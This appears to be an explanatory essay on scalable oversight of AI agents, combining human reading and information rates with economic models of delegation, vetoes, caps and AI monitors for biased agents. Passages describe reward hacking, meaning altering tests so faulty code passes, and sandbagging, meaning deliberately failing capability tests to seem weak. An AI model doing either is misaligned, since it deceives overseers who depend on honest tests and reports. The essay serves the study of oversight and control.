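# Overseeing AI agents that know more than a human can absorb or check

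## What limits an overseer's time to read, understand and check

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little direction. It looks things up, writes and runs code, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. Its overseer is the person it works for, who answers for the outcome. Suppose a company's head of billing asks an agent to find out why some customers pay too much. The agent works for three days and nights, reading the billing code and customer records, testing fixes, and keeping a log of everything it does, which grows to a million words. It then gives her a report of about 400 words, in which it attributes the problem to a rounding error, proposes a fix and recommends refunds for 2,100 customers.

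She now has two options, which economists call communication and delegation. Under communication, the better-informed agent reports and she chooses the action. She reads the page, perhaps asks a question or two, and then approves, changes or rejects the repair, so her decision is based on 400 words. Under delegation, the agent installs the repair and pays the refunds on its own judgement. This uses everything the agent has learned, but any preferences it has that she doesn't share also affect the decision.

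That second problem is called bias, the gap between the action the agent prefers and the action the overseer would prefer if she knew what the agent knows. An agent whose developers rewarded it for closing cases quickly might prefer a refund list that is short and easy to defend to one that is complete. The overseer can't rely on the agent's report to expose this, because much of it is likely to be cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send and that the receiver cannot verify. A claim that the repair passed every test is cheap talk unless she can rerun the tests. In Wouter Dessein's economic model of the choice, which the next section works through, delegation is better when the bias is small compared with what the overseer doesn't know.

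AI safety researchers call this problem "scalable oversight". Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), out of concern about training systems on goals that are impractical for people to evaluate often. The question has since widened, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) frames it as how a less capable supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system.

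An overseer's bandwidth is the amount of information she can take in and use in the time she has. The limit on what can reach her is worth separating from the limits on what she can understand and check, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Sending her information faster doesn't make a difficult argument easier to follow, and a person can sometimes check a result that she could never have worked out.

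### How fast people read

An overseer reading 240 words a minute needs about 69 hours to read the million words the agent wrote. That is nearly nine working days, compared with the three the agent took to write them. The one-page report takes less than two minutes to read.

The reading speed comes from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average and fiction at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so the log would take them between 56 and 95 hours. Textbooks long gave 300 as the normal rate, which Brysbaert traces to easy material and unusually good readers. For example, one early experimenter timed 20 university students on pages from an interesting novel, and a much-copied table of ten skilled readers seems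 to describe MIT undergraduates.

An overseer can't make up for limited time by speed reading, because the eye picks up only a few letters each time it stops on a line and needs time to move on. Brysbaert cites a review in which Keith Rayner and colleagues concluded that nobody reads more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

Even 240 words a minute is probably generous to an overseer, who is reading in order to catch mistakes. Some old reading tests come closer to her job. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students went through paragraphs of about 52 words and had to mark a word near the end that didn't fit. Students tested in 1928 managed 154 words a minute, and students tested in 1978 managed 130. On a similar test with easy paragraphs, the psychologist Miles Tinker got about 309. Tinker objected to the harder tests because the odd words seemed too difficult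 to notice in normal reading, so that students had to trade speed against accuracy. As a complaint about measuring reading speed this is fair, but it describes the overseer's position rather well. At 130 words a minute the log takes 128 hours. (The harder tests also used harder prose, so hunting for errors can't account for the whole difference.)

### Ten bits a second

Word count is a crude measure of information, since a reader may learn almost nothing from a line of routine log output but change her decision because of a single figure. Information theory uses bits instead. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be distinguished. Twenty well-chosen yes/no questions can therefore identify one item among about a million.

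Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used this unit to compare human activities. They ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and they leave out variations that make no difference to the task. Their standard example is an expert typist who copies English at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

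$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

How hard the typist strikes a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

People take in information slowly even when they don't yet have to act on it, so slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, covers his eyes and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and a recent record holder needed about 5.5 seconds of inspection, so he took in roughly 12 bits a second. A champion at memorizing binary digits managed about 5 bits a second, and a champion at memorizing shuffled cards about 18. By comparison, the eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit more than a billion bits a second.

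Zheng and Meister answer some objections to the estimate. People with photographic memories, if they existed, would win memory contests, and the winners perform at the rates just given. One report from 1970 implies about 100 bits a second for a single subject, but no supporting study followed. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would raise the figure enormously. He told the newspaper, though, that he found the argument close to airtight for conscious tasks, and reading a report is a conscious task. Sauerbrei and a co-author later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*.

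The number is awkward to apply to oversight because the paper's own table gives higher rates for reading English (28 to 45 bits a second) and recognizing objects (30 to 50). The rate also depends on the unit. Speech carries about 39 bits a second counted by sounds and about 13 counted by words, according to figures collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Brysbaert's reading rate, at one bit per character, is about 20 bits a second. So "ten bits a second" is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The choice hardly matters for the billing log, which holds five million bits at five bits a word and would take 139 hours to read at 10 bits a second or 69 hours at 20.

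A better interface is unlikely to help much either. Elon Musk has said the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to create a high-bandwidth link between people and AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate through such a link at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can carry. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that more electrodes might not raise this rate, because it depends on how fast a person can form and select the distinctions that matter to the task, and that speed may grow more slowly than the number of signals a device can record.

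Traffic runs the other way too, whenever the overseer asks a question or gives an instruction. *Leverage Laws* (2026) therefore splits an exchange into two flows. If a fraction α of the total information *I* goes from human to agent, the exchange takes

$$t = \frac{\alpha I}{\rho_{\text{in}}} + \frac{(1-\alpha) I}{\rho_{\text{out}}},$$

where ρ<sub>in</sub> is the rate at which she can speak or type and ρ<sub>out</sub> the rate at which she can read, listen or look. The formula counts only useful bits, and the paper postpones the question of which bits are useful. In the billing case that question is most of the difficulty. Somebody has to choose which 400 words out of a million she will see, and the only party that has read the million is the agent.

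### Understanding and checking

Even if the log reached the head of billing instantly, she would still have to make sense of it, and people do this one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although a player who could weigh them all at once would have a large advantage. An agent's work is hard to follow one piece at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes supervision as maintaining a mental model of a large and varied stream of information while the agent produces it. In her case, the stream contains code, database queries, failed repairs and the reasons for abandoning them, and she may not be able to read code at all.

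A short report eases this load but creates another problem. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring. If the page opens with the rounding error, she sees the agent's conclusion first and may then find it hard to imagine another cause, even if everything on the page is true.

Checking can require much less information than understanding. A person has to absorb 65 bits to take in a scrambled cube, but can see at a glance whether a cube is solved, which is a single bit. Similarly, the head of billing can pick twenty customers from the refund list and work out their bills by hand without understanding the repair.

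But a solved cube looks the same whether someone turned it or took it apart and put the pieces back in order. An AI agent does the equivalent in "reward hacking", when it satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was supposed to capture, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) concludes that users have to review how an agent worked as well as its output. To do that, they have to go back to the log. She also can't tell from the twenty bills she worked out by hand whether the agent wrongly left customers off the list. How quick a check can be depends on the claim and on whether a correct-looking result is enough.

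### How many agents one person can supervise

An overseer seldom has only one agent. Researchers who study robots met this problem before AI agents existed in their present form, and they have a formula for it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time (*NT*), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (*IE*) is, roughly, the time each intervention takes. One robot then occupies a fraction *IE*/(*IE* + *NT*) of the supervisor's time, and the number she can handle, the "fan-out", is the inverse:

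$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE} = \frac{NT}{IE} + 1.$$

If an agent can work alone for thirty minutes and each intervention takes five, the fan-out, or the number of agents one overseer can manage, is 30/5 + 1 = 7. While one agent works alone, she has time to attend to six others, and the "+1" is for the first agent. The formula counts an agent as working while she attends to it. If agents defer, stopping to wait for her approval before they act, she still manages seven, but only six are working at any moment.

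The formula did reasonably well in a test with simulated robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people, with 18 robots each, race to find ten targets in a maze for prize money. People kept an average of 1.5 robots going when the robots were the simplest kind, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, they kept 9.1 of the planning robots going. Nobody can time what goes on in a user's head, so the researchers computed interaction effort from the other two quantities. It should have been the same for all three kinds of robot, because the interface was identical. It was the same, within statistical error, in these two races, but not when a smaller screen forced people to scroll or when the robots' speed varied. The researchers concluded that the relationship is more complicated than the equation.

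In their first attempt to measure neglect time, they set robots going in a maze with nobody in charge and timed how long each kept making progress. The results were consistently too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. How long a supervisor leaves a machine alone therefore depends on trust as well as on what the machine can do by itself.

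Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that the simple ratio also leaves out the work of switching between robots. The supervisor has to decide which robot to attend to next, then recall what it was doing and what had gone wrong. Both take more effort as the number of robots grows, so interaction effort isn't a constant. They suspect that regaining context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. The same may well be true of a person who switches between a billing fault, a contract and a security patch.

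The estimate also leaves out waiting. An overseer who spends five minutes on each of seven agents has no slack in a 35-minute cycle, so if two agents need her at once, one stands idle and she can't catch up. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one human, so each answer delays every other task waiting for them. Adding a task can even change which of two others the human should answer first. The paper recommends that systems coordinate the agents' questions centrally and weigh each question against the attention it uses. It also recommends that agents keep working after they ask and withdraw questions they settle themselves.

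The formula also treats an overseer's last intervention of the day as equal to her first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents work faster than people can review. Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and people who trust the output too much stop forming their own view of the task. Saturation can begin long before anything visibly fails, so an overseer who still answers every request on time may no longer be checking them.

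For the billing agent, which ran alone for 72 hours, the formula's result varies widely with how the supervisor checks the work. If she spends five minutes on the one-page report, she can supervise 865 such agents. If she reads the log, she can supervise only two, and that assumes she never sleeps. The right number depends on whether the agent was doing acceptable work for those 72 hours, and she can't tell that from how busy it was. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a robot that approaches its target quickly while driving into a dead end. In their maze the supervisor could see when a robot had stopped, but an agent that has misunderstood the billing code may keep producing log entries at the usual rate.

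## Taking advice from a better-informed agent or letting it decide

Suppose the billing agent has gathered a batch of suspect charges. Some of them were correct, so the company owes no refund on those. The agent knows what share of the batch was correct, but the head of billing thinks any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. She wants to refuse refunds on exactly the share that was correct. The agent wants to refuse a little more, since it would then have a shorter refund list to defend.

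*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a better-informed party will reveal to a less-informed one when the messages are cheap talk. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) examines whether the less-informed party should hand over the decision instead of asking for advice. School algebra is enough to solve one version of the problem, and recent work on AI still builds on it.

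### Why the agent can report only roughly

θ is the true share, and *a* is the share she refuses. Her loss is (*a* − θ)² and the agent's is (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is the agent's bias, so she wants *a* = θ and the agent wants *a* = θ + *b*. If *b* = 0.05, the agent wants to refuse five percentage points more than the true share. In the model, *a* can exceed 100% when θ is close to 1, which makes no sense for refunds but keeps the algebra simple. Both sides know *b*, and the agent's message can be any length.

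The agent can't credibly report θ exactly. If she took its number at face value, it would report θ + 0.05 and get its way. If she subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, it would add 0.10, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.) A vague report is credible because the agent can't exaggerate by a little. To push her decision upwards, it has to claim that θ lies in the next interval, which for most values of θ would move her further than the agent wants.

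The position of the boundaries follows from this. When she hears an interval, her best choice is its midpoint. If θ falls exactly on the boundary *t*<sub>i</sub>, the agent must be indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints, so the action it wants lies halfway between them:

$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad t_{i+1}-t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

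Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, then *N* intervals have a total length of *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, the maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, but before the agent learns θ, both sides prefer the one with the most.

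With *b* = 0.05, the agent can use up to three intervals. It can tell her that the share is under 13%, between 13% and 47%, or over 47%, and she then refuses 7%, 30% or 73%, respectively. The higher intervals are wider because the agent would like her to believe the share is high whether or not it is.

Her average squared error within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Adding up ℓ³/12 over all the intervals gives

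$$\text{loss from communication} = \frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is what *N* equal intervals would cost, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

### When she should let the agent decide

Under delegation the agent always chooses θ + *b*, so it is always wrong by *b* and she loses *b*².

| Bias *b* | Intervals *N* | Loss if the agent reports | Loss if the agent decides |
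|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

At a bias of 0.05, her loss is more than six times as large when she takes advice as when she delegates. The typical error (the square root of the loss) is about 13 percentage points when she decides and 5 when the agent does. At a bias of 0.25, only one interval is left, so she learns nothing from the report and refuses half the refunds whatever it contains. Her loss is then 1/12, and delegation is worse only when *b*² exceeds 1/12, at a bias above about 0.289.

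In the uniform case, the overseer prefers to delegate if the bias is smaller than this threshold, which is the standard deviation of θ, the quantity she doesn't know. Dessein's general result is that she prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty.

More oddly, the formula implies that she should never act on the agent's advice in this version of the problem. With two or more intervals, (*N*² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term alone is at least *b*². She would therefore do better to let the agent decide whenever its report contains any information. It follows that if she shouldn't let it decide, its report is worthless.

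*Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) singles out Dessein's finding that a human should delegate to a better-informed agent when the agent's bias, *b*, is tiny, even though its reports are more precise then. As *b* shrinks, the loss from communication falls roughly in proportion to *b* (it is about *b*/3), whereas the loss from delegation falls with *b*². At *b* = 0.005 the agent can distinguish ten intervals, but the loss from taking its advice is still 66 times the loss from delegating. The agent would also rather decide. Because the human allows for its bias, her choices are right on average, so the agent gains nothing on average from slanting its reports, and both sides lose information.

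The model's most worrying assumption for AI is that the same bias distorts both the agent's reports and its actions. If an AI system reported honestly but acted with a bias, its reports would lose no information in this model, and the human overseer should make every decision herself.

### Vetoes, intermediaries and shared control

An approval step lets the overseer refuse anything the agent proposes. Dessein found that keeping this veto typically leaves the overseer worse off than letting the agent decide, unless their conflict of interest is extreme.

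The refund example shows how that can happen. Suppose that the company refuses half the refunds after a veto, and that *b* is again 0.05. If the true share is 0.30, the agent proposes 0.35. She works out the true share from the proposal and accepts, because 0.35 is closer to it than 0.50 is. If the true share is 0.52, she would veto a proposal of 0.57, because the fallback of 0.50 is closer. If the true share is 0.56, the agent would like 0.61, but she would veto that proposal because she can't distinguish it from an exaggerated one made when the true share is 0.52. In one equilibrium, the agent therefore proposes 0.70 whenever the true share is between 0.55 and 0.65. She accepts, because the average share in that range is 0.60, which is as close to 0.70 as to 0.50.

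She loses 0.0032 with the veto and 0.0025 without it, but 0.0159 if she asks for advice and chooses for herself. So if her company insists on a human signature, she should accept or reject the agent's proposal without adjusting it. The finding on vetoes has exceptions. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, mention a model by Marino in which a veto helps even when the bias is small, because it makes the agent drop some poor projects.

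Dessein also identified cases in which the overseer should delegate to an intermediary. An agent with a bias of 0.25 would send her worthless reports, but it will tell an intermediary with a bias of 0.125, which is closer to its own, which of two intervals θ lies in. If the intermediary then decides, her loss is 0.0521, compared with 0.0625 if she delegates directly to the agent. When the agent's bias is small, direct delegation is better. At a bias of 0.05, her loss is 0.0025 with direct delegation and 0.0090 with an intermediary whose bias is half the agent's. An intermediary can also help without deciding anything. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a senior official who filters a junior's reports and has the opposite bias. This filtering can improve communication enough to reverse Dessein's ranking.

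An overseer can also get better reports by ruling out some of her own choices before she hears from the agent. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study an overseer who can make only this commitment. The choices she keeps lean towards what the agent wants, so the agent has less reason to distort its report, and she can end up better off than if she let the agent decide.

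In Alonso's model of two linked decisions, letting the agent make one decision makes its reports about the other more informative if the two are complements, meaning that doing more of one makes it worth doing more of the other. The reports become less informative if the decisions are substitutes. Sharing control is worthwhile in this model only when the conflict of interest is mild and the agent is inclined to overstate.

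### Yes-or-no decisions

Much real oversight involves a yes-or-no choice, such as whether the head of billing approves the repair. This changes the comparison between advice and delegation.

In the model of Garfagnini and colleagues, a project is either good or bad, and the agent sees a signal between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good projects. Suppose that 40% of repairs work, and that the overseer gains as much from a working repair as she loses from a faulty one. In the simplest version of the model, she would approve repairs with a signal above 0.60 if she could see it. An agent that gains twice as much as she does from a working repair recommends every repair with a signal above 0.43. She still follows its recommendations, because 62.5% of the repairs it recommends work, so the outcome is the same as if she had let the agent decide.

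When the overseer chooses from a sliding scale, she can correct for the agent's bias, and the agent responds by making its report less precise. When she has only two options, she can't partly adjust her choice, so she gets the agent's information but the bias affects her decision in full. Once the bias is large enough, she does best to reject everything, and keeping the decision is then better than delegating it.

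An overseer who has no information of her own and approves the agent's recommendation is therefore delegating the decision, even if her job is to make it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Dessein's condition to AI decision support. It draws on the distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole make between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information.

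Garfagnini and colleagues find that taking advice is better than delegating when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't, for example that complaints began before the faulty code went live. She could reproduce delegation by following a yes-or-no recommendation whenever her own evidence is inconclusive, and more detailed messages let her do better. Taking advice is also better than requiring both parties to vote in favour, because an agent that knows she must agree too can be less careful.

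### Agents that choose what to learn

In Dessein's model, the agent already knows θ, but a real agent has to find it out, and what it looks for may depend on who will decide.

In Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2018), an expert can study both the best action for the decision-maker and the best action for himself. The two are positively correlated and equally uncertain, and without further information both parties would keep the status quo. If the expert is going to decide, he learns his own best action perfectly and takes it. The decision-maker's average loss is then 2(1 − ρ)σ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is the variance of each best action.

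If the agent has to persuade the principal instead of deciding himself, she discounts advice that is based on what is good for him. If she discounts it heavily enough, he does better to learn exactly which action is best for her and only roughly which is best for himself, because then she has a reason to listen. In these cases, which arise when news is likely to cause extreme disagreement, communication is better than delegation.

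The argument requires the decision-maker to see what the adviser studied, though not what he found. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant whose file requests the firm can easily monitor. If he could study in secret, he would have no incentive to adjust what he studies, and communication would work badly. An AI agent's log might let an overseer monitor it in the same way, and a list of the files it opened is much shorter than the full log.

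The agent may also not look hard enough. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two policies, one of which is right. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for being right and gives up 0.2 points to check. An agent that is already 90% sure expects to gain only 0.1 from checking, so it doesn't check. One that is 60% sure expects to gain 0.4, so it does. In the paper's full model, the best agent leans the same way as the overseer but is less certain than her, so closer agreement with the overseer isn't always better. This holds whether she delegates the decision or only asks for a recommendation.

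### When nobody knows the bias

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows *b*. She can often guess a salesman's bias from his commission, but an AI system's preferences emerge from training, and even its developers are unsure what they are.

If *b* is uncertain, full delegation costs her the average of *b*². Write *b̄* for the mean bias and σ² now for its variance. Then

$$E[b^2] = E\big[(\bar b + (b-\bar b))^2\big] = \bar b^2 + 2\bar b\,E[b-\bar b] + E\big[(b-\bar b)^2\big] = \bar b^2 + \sigma^2,$$

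because the average deviation from the mean is zero. An agent with a known bias of 0.1 costs her 0.01. If 0.1 is only the mean and the standard deviation is 0.3, the cost is 0.10, and she would do better to ignore the agent and refuse half the refunds. Even an agent with no bias on average doesn't deserve full discretion once the standard deviation is above 0.289.

Uncertainty about the agent's bias can also make taking its advice better than letting it decide. Garfagnini and colleagues report that Ottaviani showed this in 2000 for Crawford and Sobel's model. However, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation under uncertainty as a calculation of expected value. By this measure, when a more capable agent can take on different problems, delegating to it can be better than delegating to a perfectly aligned agent with a narrower range, even if the more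 capable agent is somewhat misaligned.

### Limits on what the agent may do

A choice between only full discretion and none is too limited. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) adds the option of letting the agent choose from a permitted set of actions. The draft is preliminary, and its applications are deliberately simple, keeping the quadratic losses and assuming that the bias is never negative.

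Suppose the agent may refuse any share of refunds up to a cap *c*. The cap makes a difference whenever θ + *b* is above *c*, so for every θ between *c* − *b* and 1. Raising it slightly helps her if θ is above the cap and hurts her if θ is below. The gains grow with (1 − *c*)² and the losses with *b*², so the best cap balances the two. When *b* is uncertain, its average square takes the place of *b*²:

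$$c^* = 1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

This holds as long as the resulting cap is at least as high as any bias the agent might have. For a known bias of 0.25, the cap is 0.75 and reduces her loss from 0.0625 to 0.0417, which is also less than her loss with the halfway intermediary. With the best cap, delegation beats deciding alone for any known bias up to 0.5, compared with 0.289 without a cap.

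Asking the agent how biased it is and setting the cap to match doesn't help. The overseer would want a tighter cap for a more biased agent, so every agent would claim to have little bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap for all agents does at least as well as any set of caps based on reported bias.

A related problem affects capability tests, which AI companies often use to decide how much freedom to give a system. A capable system can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak system can't fake a pass. If more capable systems are less biased, the company can loosen the cap for systems that do well, so a capable system has no reason to hide its ability. Testing then works as well as knowing each system's capability and bias. But if more capable systems are more biased, the company would want to tighten the cap as capability rises, so strong systems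 would pretend to be weak. Testing then does no better than giving every system the same cap.

Bergemann and colleagues use the same formula to put a value on interpretability, by which they mean a narrow range of beliefs about the bias, measured by σ². Researchers narrow those beliefs by testing an AI system's behaviour or examining its internal workings. A lower σ² and a lower *b̄*² are interchangeable in setting the cap, but they reinforce each other in reducing the overseer's loss, at least when uncertainty is symmetric. She gives a better-aligned agent more discretion, so mistakes about its remaining bias do more damage and lowering σ² helps her more.

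When the agent's discretion is capped, more uncertainty about its bias can help. At a mean bias of 0.31, more uncertainty is harmful while the standard deviation is below about 0.22 and beneficial above that. The cap limits the damage if the bias turns out to be high, and if it turns out to be low, the agent uses its discretion well. The choice of training method can therefore depend on whether there will be a cap. In one example, the designers can lower the mean bias only by becoming less sure of it. Designers who plan to give full discretion stop at a mean of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11, while those who plan to set a cap continue to about 0.28 and 0.20.

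### A weak monitor for a strong agent

The overseer may not have time to set limits herself, so Bergemann and colleagues also let her appoint a second AI system as a monitor. The monitor can't do the agent's job and doesn't know θ, but it can see the agent's bias, for example by reading the reasoning the agent writes out. The monitor has its own bias, *w*.

She decides how much power to give the monitor. She might let it only approve or reject the agent, with rejection imposing the 50% fallback, or let it choose the agent's permitted actions, or let it set the agent's rewards. A monitor that sets the rewards can make the agent do exactly what the monitor prefers, so she loses *w*² whatever the agent's bias.

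Giving the monitor more power isn't always better for her. Suppose *w* = 0.1 and the agent has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. A monitor that can only approve or reject will approve the biased agent, because that agent is only 0.2 from the monitor's own position. Her loss is then 0.09, compared with 0.0833 if the monitor had rejected it. Limiting the monitor to approval or rejection is still best if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, because an unbiased agent is then left alone. Above about 12%, she should let the monitor set rewards, and between about 9% and 12%, she should let it choose the permitted actions.

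Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward schedules that removes the problem altogether, provided she knows an upper limit on the monitor's bias. Each schedule cancels one level of bias in the agent and includes extreme actions that tempt the agent only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. A monitor that tries to tilt the agent towards its own preference risks an extreme action, which it would dislike far more than it would like the tilt. It therefore picks the right schedule, and the agent chooses *a* = θ. The scheme relies on the monitor reading the agent's bias perfectly and the agent responding to rewards exactly as calculated. If either made a mistake, the agent might take one of the extreme actions.

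### Limits on what the AI is told

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) restricts the AI's information instead of its actions. The AI wants either to help or to do as much harm as possible, and the designer doesn't know which. In the main example, which is medical, treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0.

Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment. The designer tells the AI about a trait that 40% of patients have and asks how the trait relates to needing treatment. In the best case, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer treats only them, for an average payoff of 0.4. A harmful AI could claim that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other patients do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim is consistent with everything the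 designer knows. The designer then treats the 60% without the trait, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6. Ignoring the AI and treating nobody would have given 0.

A designer who can't tell which of the AI's answers are lies can still limit how many patients they affect by restricting what the AI learns. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI learns only a trait that singles out 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. Singling out more patients improves the best case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate. This works when fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of the patients in a group need treatment. In a group where half need it, the AI can steer treatment to the 1% or to the other 99%, so the designer faces a worse trade-off.

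A designer who trusts the AI completely tells it everything useful. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, the best policy is to withdraw the AI from one group after another, starting with those where the answer is already fairly clear and ending with those near 50–50. In one version, the designer can also limit how informative the traits are. If at most a third of patients need treatment, a designer with moderate trust in the AI picks traits that identify some patients who certainly need it and lumps everyone else together, so the AI's evidence can be decisive for treatment but never against it.

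Under this approach, the head of billing would let the agent see a few unusual accounts and handle the rest by a standard rule. That makes sense for refunds, because she knows roughly what share of past complaints was justified and can check the agent's claims against it. The approach is harder to apply to the repair, because an agent that can't see most of the billing code is unlikely to find the fault.

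## Short reports and costly attention

An agent that has to find a fault in the billing code needs to see most of the code, so it ends up knowing far more than it can pass on. In Dessein's model, the overseer misses something only because the agent wants a different decision. But the head of billing is only going to read 400 words, so she would miss most of what her agent knows even if they both wanted the same decision.

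### Moving the decision to the knowledge

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, start from this second kind of loss. They call knowledge "specific" if it is costly to transfer between people and "general" if it is cheap to transfer. A transfer counts only if the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book doesn't transfer the knowledge in it. To bring a decision and the relevant knowledge together, a firm can move either the knowledge to the person who has the right to decide or the right to the person who has the knowledge. It should move the right if moving the knowledge would cost more.

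Prices and quantities are general knowledge, because people can add them up and send them anywhere. People can't do this with most knowledge of particular circumstances. Jensen and Meckling use the economist Friedrich Hayek's example of half-filled freighters. The total empty space in all the ships at sea is easy to report, but a merchant can't use it to decide which ship to load, or where and when. Similarly, if some of the refunds in the billing report are doubtful, a reader can't tell which ones from the figure of 2,100 customers.

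In hindsight, a single fact often looks easy to pass on. If a repair goes wrong because the same code also calculates sales tax, one more sentence in the report would have prevented it. But the agent could have picked out that sentence only if it had known beforehand that sales tax would be the problem. Otherwise it would have had to report every fact of that sort, most of which the reader would never use. Jensen and Meckling argue that we should count the effort of sending all those facts, not just the one that mattered.

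Moving the decision also has a drawback, because whoever receives it has their own aims. Jensen and Meckling picture a decision moving down a firm, one level at a time, from the chief executive towards the people with the relevant knowledge. With each step, the cost of poor information falls and the cost of conflicting aims rises. The decision should stop where another step would raise the second cost by as much as it lowers the first. Even there, poor information and conflicting aims both lead to some bad decisions. Jensen and Meckling draw the two cost curves but don't estimate them, and they think better technology could favour moving decisions either up or down the firm. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed sales information to direct its shops from headquarters, sometimes hour by hour. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who then chose their own stock.

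### Ten bits about many facts

A small invented calculation shows how the balance between letting the agent choose and letting the overseer choose shifts as the agent learns more. Losses are squared, as in the refund example. The agent knows *d* independent facts, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and either the agent or the overseer must choose a number to match each fact. If the agent chooses, it misses every fact by its bias *b*, and the overseer loses *b*² per fact. If the overseer chooses, she first gets an honest ten-bit report.

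With no information about a fact, she picks 0.5 and expects to lose 1/12, as before. One bit tells her which half of the range the fact lies in. She then picks the middle of that half and expects to lose 1/48. Each further bit halves the range again and divides the loss by four. The first bit spent on a fact therefore saves 1/16 and the second only 1/64, so the agent should give one bit to as many facts as it can before it gives any fact a second. With ten or more facts, ten of them get one bit each and the others get nothing, which makes her average loss per fact

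$$\frac{1}{d}\left(10\cdot\frac{1}{48} + (d-10)\cdot\frac{1}{12}\right) = \frac{1}{12}\left(1-\frac{7.5}{d}\right).$$

Delegation is better when *b*² is smaller than this, so the square root of her loss is the largest bias she should tolerate.

| Facts the agent knows | Bits per fact | Her loss per fact if she decides | Delegation is better if the bias is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00000008 | 0.0003 |
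| 10 | 1 | 0.0208 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 1 for ten facts, 0 for ninety | 0.0771 | 0.278 |
| Any number, no report | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.289 |

She should not delegate to an agent with a bias of 0.15 that knows 10 facts, but she should delegate to one with a bias of 0.25 that knows 100. Although the second agent is more biased, deciding for herself is now a worse alternative because ten bits cover a much smaller part of what she has to decide. In Dessein's model she should make every decision herself if the agent reports honestly, but with short reports she often shouldn't.

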